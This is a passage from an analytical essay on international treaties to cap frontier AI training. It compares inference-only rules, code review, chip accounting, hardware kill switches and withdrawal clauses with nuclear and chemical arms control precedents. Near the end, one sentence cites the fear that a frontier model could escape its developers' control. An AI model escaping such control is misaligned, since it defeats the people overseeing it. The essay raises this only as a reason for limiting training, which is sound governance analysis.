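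Inspectors would have to tell whether a chip is training a model or running one, perhaps from its power use. The draft treaty makes this distinction the starting point for monitoring chips, but it doesn't forbid all training.

An inference-only rule would reduce latency more than a size limit would, because no company would have engineers who regularly train models. Companies would also have less reason to buy the fast networks that large training runs need. The state would still have its chips, and it could use many of them for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference.

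The distinction between running a model and developing one weakens as models get better at research. A model that can design and write up experiments does research when someone runs it. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement comes into force. A rule that allows only inference would then permit the AI research it is meant to prevent.

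Scher discusses two ways to separate permitted from forbidden work. Inspectors could require software that scans every model's inputs and outputs and flags forbidden research, much as AI companies already screen for other kinds of misuse. Companies could easily add another forbidden subject to their filters, but proving to a foreign inspector that the filters cover everything would be much harder. Alternatively, chips could be locked to an approved list of models. The closest precedent is the software locks on digital films and music, which have a poor record. Showing that a model on the list can't do research is also hard. Either measure would apply only to chips that inspectors monitor, and inference needs relatively few chips.

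The treaty's drafters would rather not depend on such controls. They argue for stopping before anyone trains a model that is dangerous just to run, because after that an agreement would also have to police inference, which would be far more intrusive.

The drafters also want to restrict research by people. If an agreement limits only compute, legal training runs will become more capable as algorithms and data improve. The drafters worry more about sudden advances than steady ones, because a sudden advance would leave little time to tighten the limits. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the operations needed about sevenfold, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate.

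Under the draft treaty, companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could serve their existing models but could no longer research more capable general ones. Work on particular applications could continue. Any training run that needed approval would have to use methods from a published list.

Scher's paper catalogues 28 ways to check such restrictions and groups them by target:

| Target | Number | Examples |
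| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence work, interviews, international search warrants |
| Known high-risk organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automatic review of code, research plans filed in advance |
| Monitored chips | 5 | Review of training methods, monitoring of what models produce |
| Spread of knowledge and models | 3 | Protecting unpublished methods and the weights of models that can do research |

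Several of these measures have existed in other fields for decades. The American nuclear regulator has kept inspectors permanently at every nuclear power plant since 1978. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none ever has. These precedents show that governments will accept such measures, but they don't show that the measures would catch a secret AI project.

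Reviewing the code of every large training run would be particularly useful against a state that does its research in secret. A small hidden laboratory might find a better training method, but it would need a great many chips to build a frontier model with it, and most of those chips are in monitored sites. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in a run's code, they would have evidence of forbidden research. To avoid detection, the state could use the method only on its own hidden chips. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the declared compute and methods don't explain, although testers can't yet predict a model's abilities well enough for this to be proof.

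Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence work would be the best way to find secret projects, and that automatic review would work best at known companies. He guesses that a credible ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. He calls this estimate speculative. Like Koopmanschap and Barten, he considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

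A ban of this kind can't remove latency, because researchers keep the knowledge they already have. There are only tens of thousands of them in the world, so governments could plausibly keep track of most. The ban's main effect on latency is to slow the decline in how much compute a breakout would need.

The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite approach to research. Plan A includes measures to slow the improvement of algorithms, but it requires developers to make their ideas public. In the online discussion of the announcement, one critic argued that this fails to prevent the most dangerous possibility, a discovery that would let modest hardware run a superhuman AI. The critic proposed penalties for sharing advanced research. Kokotajlo replied that such penalties would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and said he was open to them if governments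 had the will. Another participant asked how secrecy would help if Washington and Beijing both knew of the discovery, since each could then run the new system without telling the other.

If every country can read every advance, no country gains a lead by hiding one. But openness also increases latency, because if the agreement collapses, many more countries know how to build the best models. Secrecy would leave that knowledge with fewer states, but it would give each of them more reason to suspect the others of hiding advances.

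### Civilian and military use

An agreement that separated civilian from military AI would restrict commercial companies the least. They could train models of any size and do any research, provided that no military used the results. But it would leave all of the state's latency in place, since the state would have every chip, engineer and model that a frontier programme needs, and some of its companies would already be running such programmes. A government could break the agreement only by using a model for military purposes.

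Inspectors would have great difficulty checking a line between civilian and military uses of AI, because the evidence of what a model does for an army is inside the army's own systems. The United States has moved away from this kind of line in its chip exports to China.

Under the draft treaty, training that exceeds the limits without authorisation counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says it is for. A limit on the number of computing operations leaves less room for argument than the NPT, which does not define the manufacture of a weapon. It also applies equally to military models and to civilian ones, such as a large model built for a hospital.

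A more practical end-use line separates specialised AI from general-purpose AI. The draft treaty does this by exempting applications such as self-driving cars, and Scher suggests how inspectors might check a similar rule. An agreement could require that computer code make up no more than 5% of a model's training data and that the finished model score below a set level on tests of AI research skill. Inspectors could classify the training data, though methods for proving which data a developer used are still immature.

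Companies could then make translation or medical systems but would lose their AI coding systems, which are among their most popular products. The tests are the weaker half of the check because a low score doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. The remaining latency would be similar to that under a size limit. Training a large medical model takes the same clusters and many of the same skills as training a general model, so a specialised industry without a size limit could stay quite close to the frontier.

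### When a state breaks out openly

None of these rules can restrain a state that has decided to stop obeying them. The treaty's drafters acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones. Against open violations, they rely on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt the programme.

The drafters also consider the objection that leaving the chips in place makes breakout too fast. They estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what a breakout requires. They decided against dismantling because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they trust monitoring and the will to enforce the rules to make up for the shorter warning.

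This comes close to conceding the fourth premise for the full-industry state. With its chips in place, that state could break out in about 66 days if it had to repeat the experiments. A larger country would have far more computing power. Berg and Ho think an American national project could assemble 27 million H100-equivalents, which would perform about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days, 300,000 times the draft treaty's limit.

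An agreement would still let other governments know when a breakout had begun, because the inspectors would leave. Those governments would also know roughly how many chips the state had and where they were. They would therefore have close to the full breakout time to respond. Without an agreement, a state could finish its experiments and most of its training before anyone was sure of its intentions, leaving other governments only the remaining time.

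Smaller AI powers would gain less from expelling the inspectors. The builder, with 20,000 chips, would need 2.3 years for a training run like Grok 4's, while the rest of the world watched. It could shorten that by buying more chips, but suppliers would have strong reasons to refuse.

The fourth premise says that no safeguard could do better without destroying the industry, but some hardware controls might. Four of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include a remote switch that turns chips off, and three include licences that a chip needs to run. If those licences expired every few weeks, a state that expelled the inspectors would soon be left with useless chips. It would be in a similar position to a country that runs nuclear reactors on imported fuel.

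Koopmanschap and Barten think that monitored sites would be controllable even without such devices, since in the worst case somebody could cut the power to the whole building. Cutting the power would work against a company, but not against a state in its own territory unless the switch is somewhere the state can't reach. China and the United States are also unlikely to let each other turn off the computers that their banks and hospitals use. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave such questions of sovereignty out of their analysis, and they say that the technical work on these controls is unfinished.

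Limits on the connections between chips might be easier to accept, because nobody has to control a switch. Five of the eight proposals include them. These limits would hamper large training runs much more than inference. If an agreement divided the full-industry state's million chips into separate groups of 10,000, each group would need about four and a half years for a run the size of Grok 4's, compared with 17 days for all the chips together.

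The state could undo this by rewiring its data centres. Installing new chips usually takes three to six months, and rewiring might take about as long, though that is a guess. Adding even three months to the 66 days would more than double the total, and the companies could keep serving their customers in the meantime.

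## How agreements can work when latency cannot be removed

Most arms control agreements have left their members able to make what they renounced. Germany could almost certainly build a nuclear weapon, and any country with a modern chemical industry could make poison gas, yet both can comply with the treaties that ban these weapons. So an agreement can work while latency survives, but it must give members some other reason to think that a rival won't use its latency, or that they could cope if it did. Negotiators and theorists have looked for that reason in early warning, the threat that others would break out too, international control of the critical equipment, and rules on how states behave.

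### Warning in time to act

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues told the American State Department in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) that any system of control must produce clear danger signals early enough for other nations to act. The safeguards that inspectors have applied under the NPT since the 1970s have a similar aim. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes that aim as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and adds that the risk of early detection is meant to deter diversion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls safeguards a warning system.

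Inspectors can't physically stop a government from taking its own uranium, so they try to check often enough that it could not make a weapon between checks. The IAEA aims to notice within a month if a bomb's worth of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium has gone missing. The goal is three months for plutonium still in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. A year seems long, because a plant with 2,000 early centrifuges could turn reactor fuel into bomb material in three and a half months, but inspectors visit enrichment plants much more often than once a year.

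The safeguards agreements also cover material that a state diverts "for purposes unknown". According to the IAEA, this means that inspectors don't have to work out what the state did with the material, because it is enough that it is missing. An AI agreement could treat chip time the same way and count any large block of computing that an operator couldn't account for as a violation, whatever the operator used it for.

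Inspectors' accounts of chip use would have to be very accurate. A run the size of Grok 4's takes about 45,000 H100s running for a year, or 4.5% of the annual capacity of the full-industry state's million chips. If the accounts were off by 4.5%, the state could hide one such run every year. If they were off by 1%, hiding the same run would take about four and a half years. Inspectors would also have to check often. With monthly checks, they would find the discrepancy from an 83-day run on a fifth of the state's chips with at least 53 days of the run left. A 17-day run on the whole fleet could start and finish between two checks, although customers would notice it.

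Another weakness of warning is that governments may not act on it. North Korea expelled its inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments had almost four years to stop it and did not. In Iran's case, by contrast, exiles revealed a secret enrichment plant in 2002, and other governments had more than twenty years to negotiate, impose sanctions and finally attack. That exiles revealed the plant also shows how much inspectors can miss. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA could conclude for 75 states that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. For another 61 that had accepted its wider inspection powers, it could conclude this only for the material they had declared.

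These cases suggest that warning gives governments a choice they wouldn't otherwise have, but that an agreement that depends on warning also needs a response its members have agreed on in advance and can carry out within weeks.

### The chemical industry under a weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, comes closer to the AI problem because chemistry is used throughout the economy. Plants that make pesticides or drugs in batches can change products quickly, and some common industrial chemicals are poisons. The convention bans the weapons but leaves the industry in place. It defines a chemical weapon by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and quantity that fit that use.

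It is hard for inspectors to tell what a chemical will be used for, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how useful they are for weapons and for business.

| Schedule | Examples | Civilian use | Main controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost none | A state may hold one tonne in total, for research, medicine and protection |
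| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Some, such as inks and dyes | Declarations and inspections above fairly low quantities |
| 3 | Phosgene, a First World War gas | Very large, such as plastics | Declarations above 30 tonnes a year, inspections above 200 |

A compute agreement that banned training runs above a certain size, monitored those below it and left small runs unrestricted would have much the same structure as the Chemical Weapons Convention. Before the Covid pandemic, the convention's inspectors made only about 240 industrial visits a year among several thousand plants, so they could not have caught every violation.

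American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because they would have lost business if the United States had stayed out. Vaynman and Volpe report that the companies faced losses of about $600 million a year if other countries shut them out of regulated markets (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). A rule that only members of an AI agreement may buy advanced AI chips could give companies a similar reason to support it.

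By 2023 the convention's members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. The known violations came mainly from governments with their own weapons programmes. Syria joined in 2013, and the convention's investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. Syria also dropped chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that appears on none of the convention's three lists. Russia vetoed the renewal of a United Nations investigation into the Syrian attacks. Britain found that Russia had itself used a nerve agent in an attempted murder in Salisbury in 2018.

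This is a respectable record for an agreement that hardly touches latency, but much of that is due to the limits of the weapons. Gas kills civilians and badly protected soldiers, but it has rarely decided a war between well-equipped armies, so a government can tolerate the possibility that a rival is cheating. Vaynman and Volpe set similar conditions for cooperation on AI. A secret lead must be short and bring only a limited advantage. If a few weeks' lead in AI could decide a war, they would expect no agreement. The chemical example is therefore encouraging only to people who think a new frontier model would be militarily useful but not decisive.

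### Latency as a deterrent

Some writers have treated latency as a possible source of safety. Jonathan Schell, an American journalist, proposed in *The Abolition* (1984) that the nuclear powers dismantle their weapons but stay ready to rebuild them. Nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to make a bomb, and Schell wanted to use that knowledge as a deterrent. A state that secretly rearmed would know that its rivals could soon rearm too, so it would gain little. He would also have allowed defences against small nuclear attacks, so that a state with a few hidden bombs couldn't be sure of hitting its targets.

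The economist Thomas Schelling gave the main objection in "A World Without Nuclear Weapons?" (2009). He expected a nervous world in which a dozen countries kept plans to rebuild their arsenals at short notice and to strike one another's nuclear facilities. Every crisis would become a nuclear crisis, because the first state to get a few weapons could threaten the others or destroy their plants before they caught up.

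For AI, the size of the danger depends on the head start. Suppose two states each need 66 days to repeat the necessary experiments and complete a frontier run. If one expels its inspectors and the other takes 20 days to decide what to do, the first finishes 20 days ahead. That delay is 30% of the total time. If both needed eleven months, the same delay would be 6%, and there would be more time for diplomacy. Deterrence by latency is therefore more stable when breakout is slow, and safeguards that lengthen breakout time help.

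The AI case is less alarming than Schelling's in some ways. In his world, states go from having no nuclear weapons to having some. Under a freeze on frontier AI, both states would keep their existing models, and nuclear powers would keep their arsenals. A new model also needs testing before an army or an intelligence agency can rely on it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AI able to do most human work is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. A 20-day lead would then be useful but not decisive.

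Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so the fear of a decisive lead could start a war even if no such lead is possible. He also describes an unavoidable trade-off in Schell's idea. A state can reassure its rivals by leaving its data centres open to attack, or protect them so that its threat to restart survives a first strike, but it can't fully do both.

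Mutual latency has a different problem if the agreement is meant to prevent dangerous AI systems. It relies on the threat that if one state breaks out, another will hurry to do the same. That response may preserve a balance of power, but it would produce two programmes of the kind the agreement was meant to prevent.

### International ownership

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard et al., 1946) rejected inspection as the main safeguard, although its board had started by looking for a way to make inspection provide security. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, chaired the board, and its members included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

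The board had technical reasons for its conclusion. A single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and track where scientists worked. An agency that only inspected would soon fall behind the technology, and its inspectors could not search effectively for a factory whose operating principle they didn't know. It would also struggle to recruit good scientists for dull police work.

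The board put more weight on rivalry. If nations could build dangerous plants and had only promised not to misuse them, each would suspect the others, and that suspicion would give them a reason to cheat. The board therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own the world's uranium and thorium and operate the plants that made fissile material. Nations and companies could still do research, use medical isotopes and, under licence, run the safer types of reactor.

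This would simplify detection. When nations run their own plants, inspectors have to judge whether a lawful plant is being used unlawfully. If only the Authority may run such plants, finding any other plant is enough to establish a violation, whatever its owner says it is for. The report called this a "red light".

The United States presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding that no state should be able to veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first, and the talks deadlocked. The board had left open when the United States would stop making bombs, so the Soviet Union would have had to accept control while its rival still had a monopoly. Any country that trails in AI could make the same complaint about a plan drawn up by the leader.

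#### Compute in joint hands

The AI version of the Authority would own the large clusters needed for frontier training and rent out computing time. Companies would keep their applications, their small clusters and probably much of their inference. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a global AI project as one possible condition for relaxing a limit on training. He rates it high on verifiability but low on precedent and national sovereignty, because the project could become powerful compared with any of its members. If the condition required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the limit in force by staying out.

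A government could seize any data centre on its territory. The 1946 board faced the same problem and wanted the plants spread among nations so that none would gain an advantage by seizing those on its own soil. Suppose a joint body owned three million H100-equivalents and split them equally among ten countries. A host that seized its share could do a run like Grok 4's in about 55 days, once it had the machines working. The other nine sites together could do the run in six days. This would protect the balance between states fairly well, but it would not prevent the seizing state from building the model.

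The board's plan also relied on "denatured" plutonium, which contained other isotopes that were supposed to make it unsuitable for bombs. But plutonium with a large share of those isotopes can still be used in a weapon. The line between safe and dangerous equipment could move in AI too, since a cluster that is too small for frontier training today may be big enough after a few years of better methods. The board did expect the line to move in nuclear technology, and it wanted the Authority to do its own research so that it would be the first to know.

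#### Compute that suppliers run

In a less ambitious arrangement, a few supplier states would keep control of the chips and sell only their use. Russia supplies fuel for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr and takes the spent fuel back, so Iran gets electricity without keeping the plutonium in the spent fuel. Customers of such a service worry about being cut off, so the IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which a member can buy if its normal supply fails for political reasons. Countries that rent AI compute would probably want something similar, such as a guaranteed amount of inference from more than one supplier.

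Horowitz and Kahn argue against this kind of control in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). A group of suppliers can restrict a technology only if outsiders can't get an essential ingredient elsewhere, and they say AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved advanced chips into China, and Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own. Controls encourage this by making substitutes more profitable. If freely available models become good enough for most purposes, states will also have less need for large stocks of chips. Horowitz and Kahn would rather rely on standards bodies like those that govern civil aviation and telecommunications.

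Horowitz and Kahn's argument is strongest against controls that one bloc imposes on another. If the United States and China both belonged to the supplier group, China's ability to make chips would strengthen the agreement instead of providing a way around it. Other countries would find it much harder to build a chip industry from scratch. But Horowitz and Kahn are right that suppliers can't take back knowledge or downloaded models. Supplier control could slow a breakout towards a new frontier model while doing little about the models already in circulation.

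### Rules on conduct

An agreement could restrict only how states use AI, leaving everyone's chips and models alone. Vaynman and Volpe recommended this in 2023 for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Outsiders would need to observe actions and their effects, but not to inspect laboratories. In a small example of this approach, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

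Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge the drawback that other states can respond only after the damage is done. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* was harsher, calling it unrealistic to rely on a simple agreement to outlaw the use of atomic weapons.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas in war but not its possession, has a mixed record. Italy joined the protocol but used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. During the Second World War, Germany and Britain had large stocks of gas but did not use it on each other's armies, partly because each feared retaliation. Ethiopia had no gas to retaliate with. A ban on use alone seems to work only if the potential victim has latency or an arsenal.

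Deterrence by punishment also requires victims to know who attacked them, which is obvious in a tank invasion but may not be in an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. Mueller notes that a state is very hard to deter with threats of punishment if it expects its attack to remain secret.

In their later chapter, Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to identify by requiring special markings, separate hardware or isolated networks for AI in weapons. The cartel would make access to advanced military technology depend on following these rules. But an unmarked system could still be military, since a government could leave the mark off and put an ordinary commercial model into a missile. The markings might still help honest states reassure each other, and the cartel could check for them in weapons sold abroad.

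Rules on conduct suit dangers that come from a government's decision to attack, but they do not help if building the system is itself the dangerous act. Someone who fears that a frontier model could escape its developers' control wants to stop the training run, and a ban on misuse takes effect too late for that.

### The four states under each approach

The same approach can work well for a country with a thousand chips and badly for one with a million.

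| State | Early warning | Deterrence by latency | Joint or supplier-run compute | Rules on conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The buyer | Easy. A frontier run would take 45 years | It has no latency to threaten with | Little change, since it already relies on suppliers | It depends on others to punish violations |
| The builder | Easy today, at 2.3 years | Too slow to deter a larger state | It gives up its own clusters, on which its independence rests | It depends partly on others |
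| The host | Good if foreign companies run the sites | Weak, because the owners may not cooperate | Close to its present position | It depends on others |
| The full-industry state | Needs nearly continuous monitoring and quick decisions | Possible against a rival of similar size | It gives up control of its most valuable machines | It can retaliate for itself |

Early warning works for most countries because they have little compute. It is harder in the few states with large fleets, which are also the only states for which deterrence by latency makes sense. An agreement could sensibly use early warning for most members and rely on mutual latency among the states with large fleets. The larger members would then need to protect the smaller ones, much as West Germany and Japan relied on American nuclear weapons when they joined the NPT.

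Rules on conduct leave the civilian industry intact. So does deterrence by latency, which would also give governments a reason to subsidise data centres and engineers, as Ward-Jackson and McBride want Europe to do. Early warning lets companies keep their customers and machines but brings in inspectors, which creates the risk to trade secrets that Daley describes. If it comes with a low limit on training, frontier developers also could not train their next model.

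Joint ownership would change the industry most. A hospital or a bank might hardly notice who owned the data centre, and the host's data centres would have an international owner instead of foreign ones. But companies such as Google and Alibaba could no longer decide what their largest clusters do, which is a large part of what makes them AI companies. Supplier-run compute would restrict every country's industry except the suppliers' own, so the full-industry state would probably like it much better than the builder would.

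### Leaving the agreement

All these arrangements have to plan for a member that wants to leave. Finke looked at how comparable treaties handle this. Several, including the NPT and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, let a member withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Russia could not prevent the United States from leaving the missile defence treaty in 2002. Many governments still don't recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the NPT, but this has not affected its nuclear weapons programme.

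An agreement can omit a withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member generally can't withdraw from a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving. Finke's example of a likely change is a country outside the agreement getting a realistic chance to overtake its members.

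He recommends a withdrawal clause mainly because of that possibility. In his scenario, an outsider has acquired the chips for a run at the agreed limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so he proposes four months' notice, which would let members leave in time to stay ahead. He would drop the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

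A notice period short enough to let an honest member react to an outsider also suits a member that wants to break out. If the full-industry state respected the limits during its four-month notice period and then needed 66 days to break out, other governments would have about six months' warning. But unless the agreement forbade such preparations, the state could use the notice period to recruit researchers, collect data and rewire its data centres. A state that planned to cheat might give no notice.

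The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size of battle fleets, barred members from leaving before the end of 1936 and required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the other powers had two years to prepare. Britain laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired. The notice did not prevent a naval race, but it stopped Japan from gaining a secret head start by withdrawing.

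Notice of withdrawal from an AI agreement could also immediately trigger closer inspection and release the remaining members from their own limits. In 2009 the United Nations Security Council encouraged nuclear suppliers to reserve the right to take back equipment from a state that left its safeguards agreement. Chip suppliers could put the same condition in their contracts, though a government that had just expelled the inspectors would be unlikely to return the chips. Licences that expire unless the supplier renews them would be easier to enforce.

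Finke would have the whole agreement last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Four months' notice would matter more at the end of that term than at the beginning. Today the builder needs 2.3 years for a run the size of Grok 4's, so the notice adds little to the warning others would get. In the earlier example, the frontier stays frozen for two years while the builder's fleet grows fourfold a year and better methods cut the operations needed by two-thirds each year. The run would then take about six days, and the notice would be most of the warning others had.
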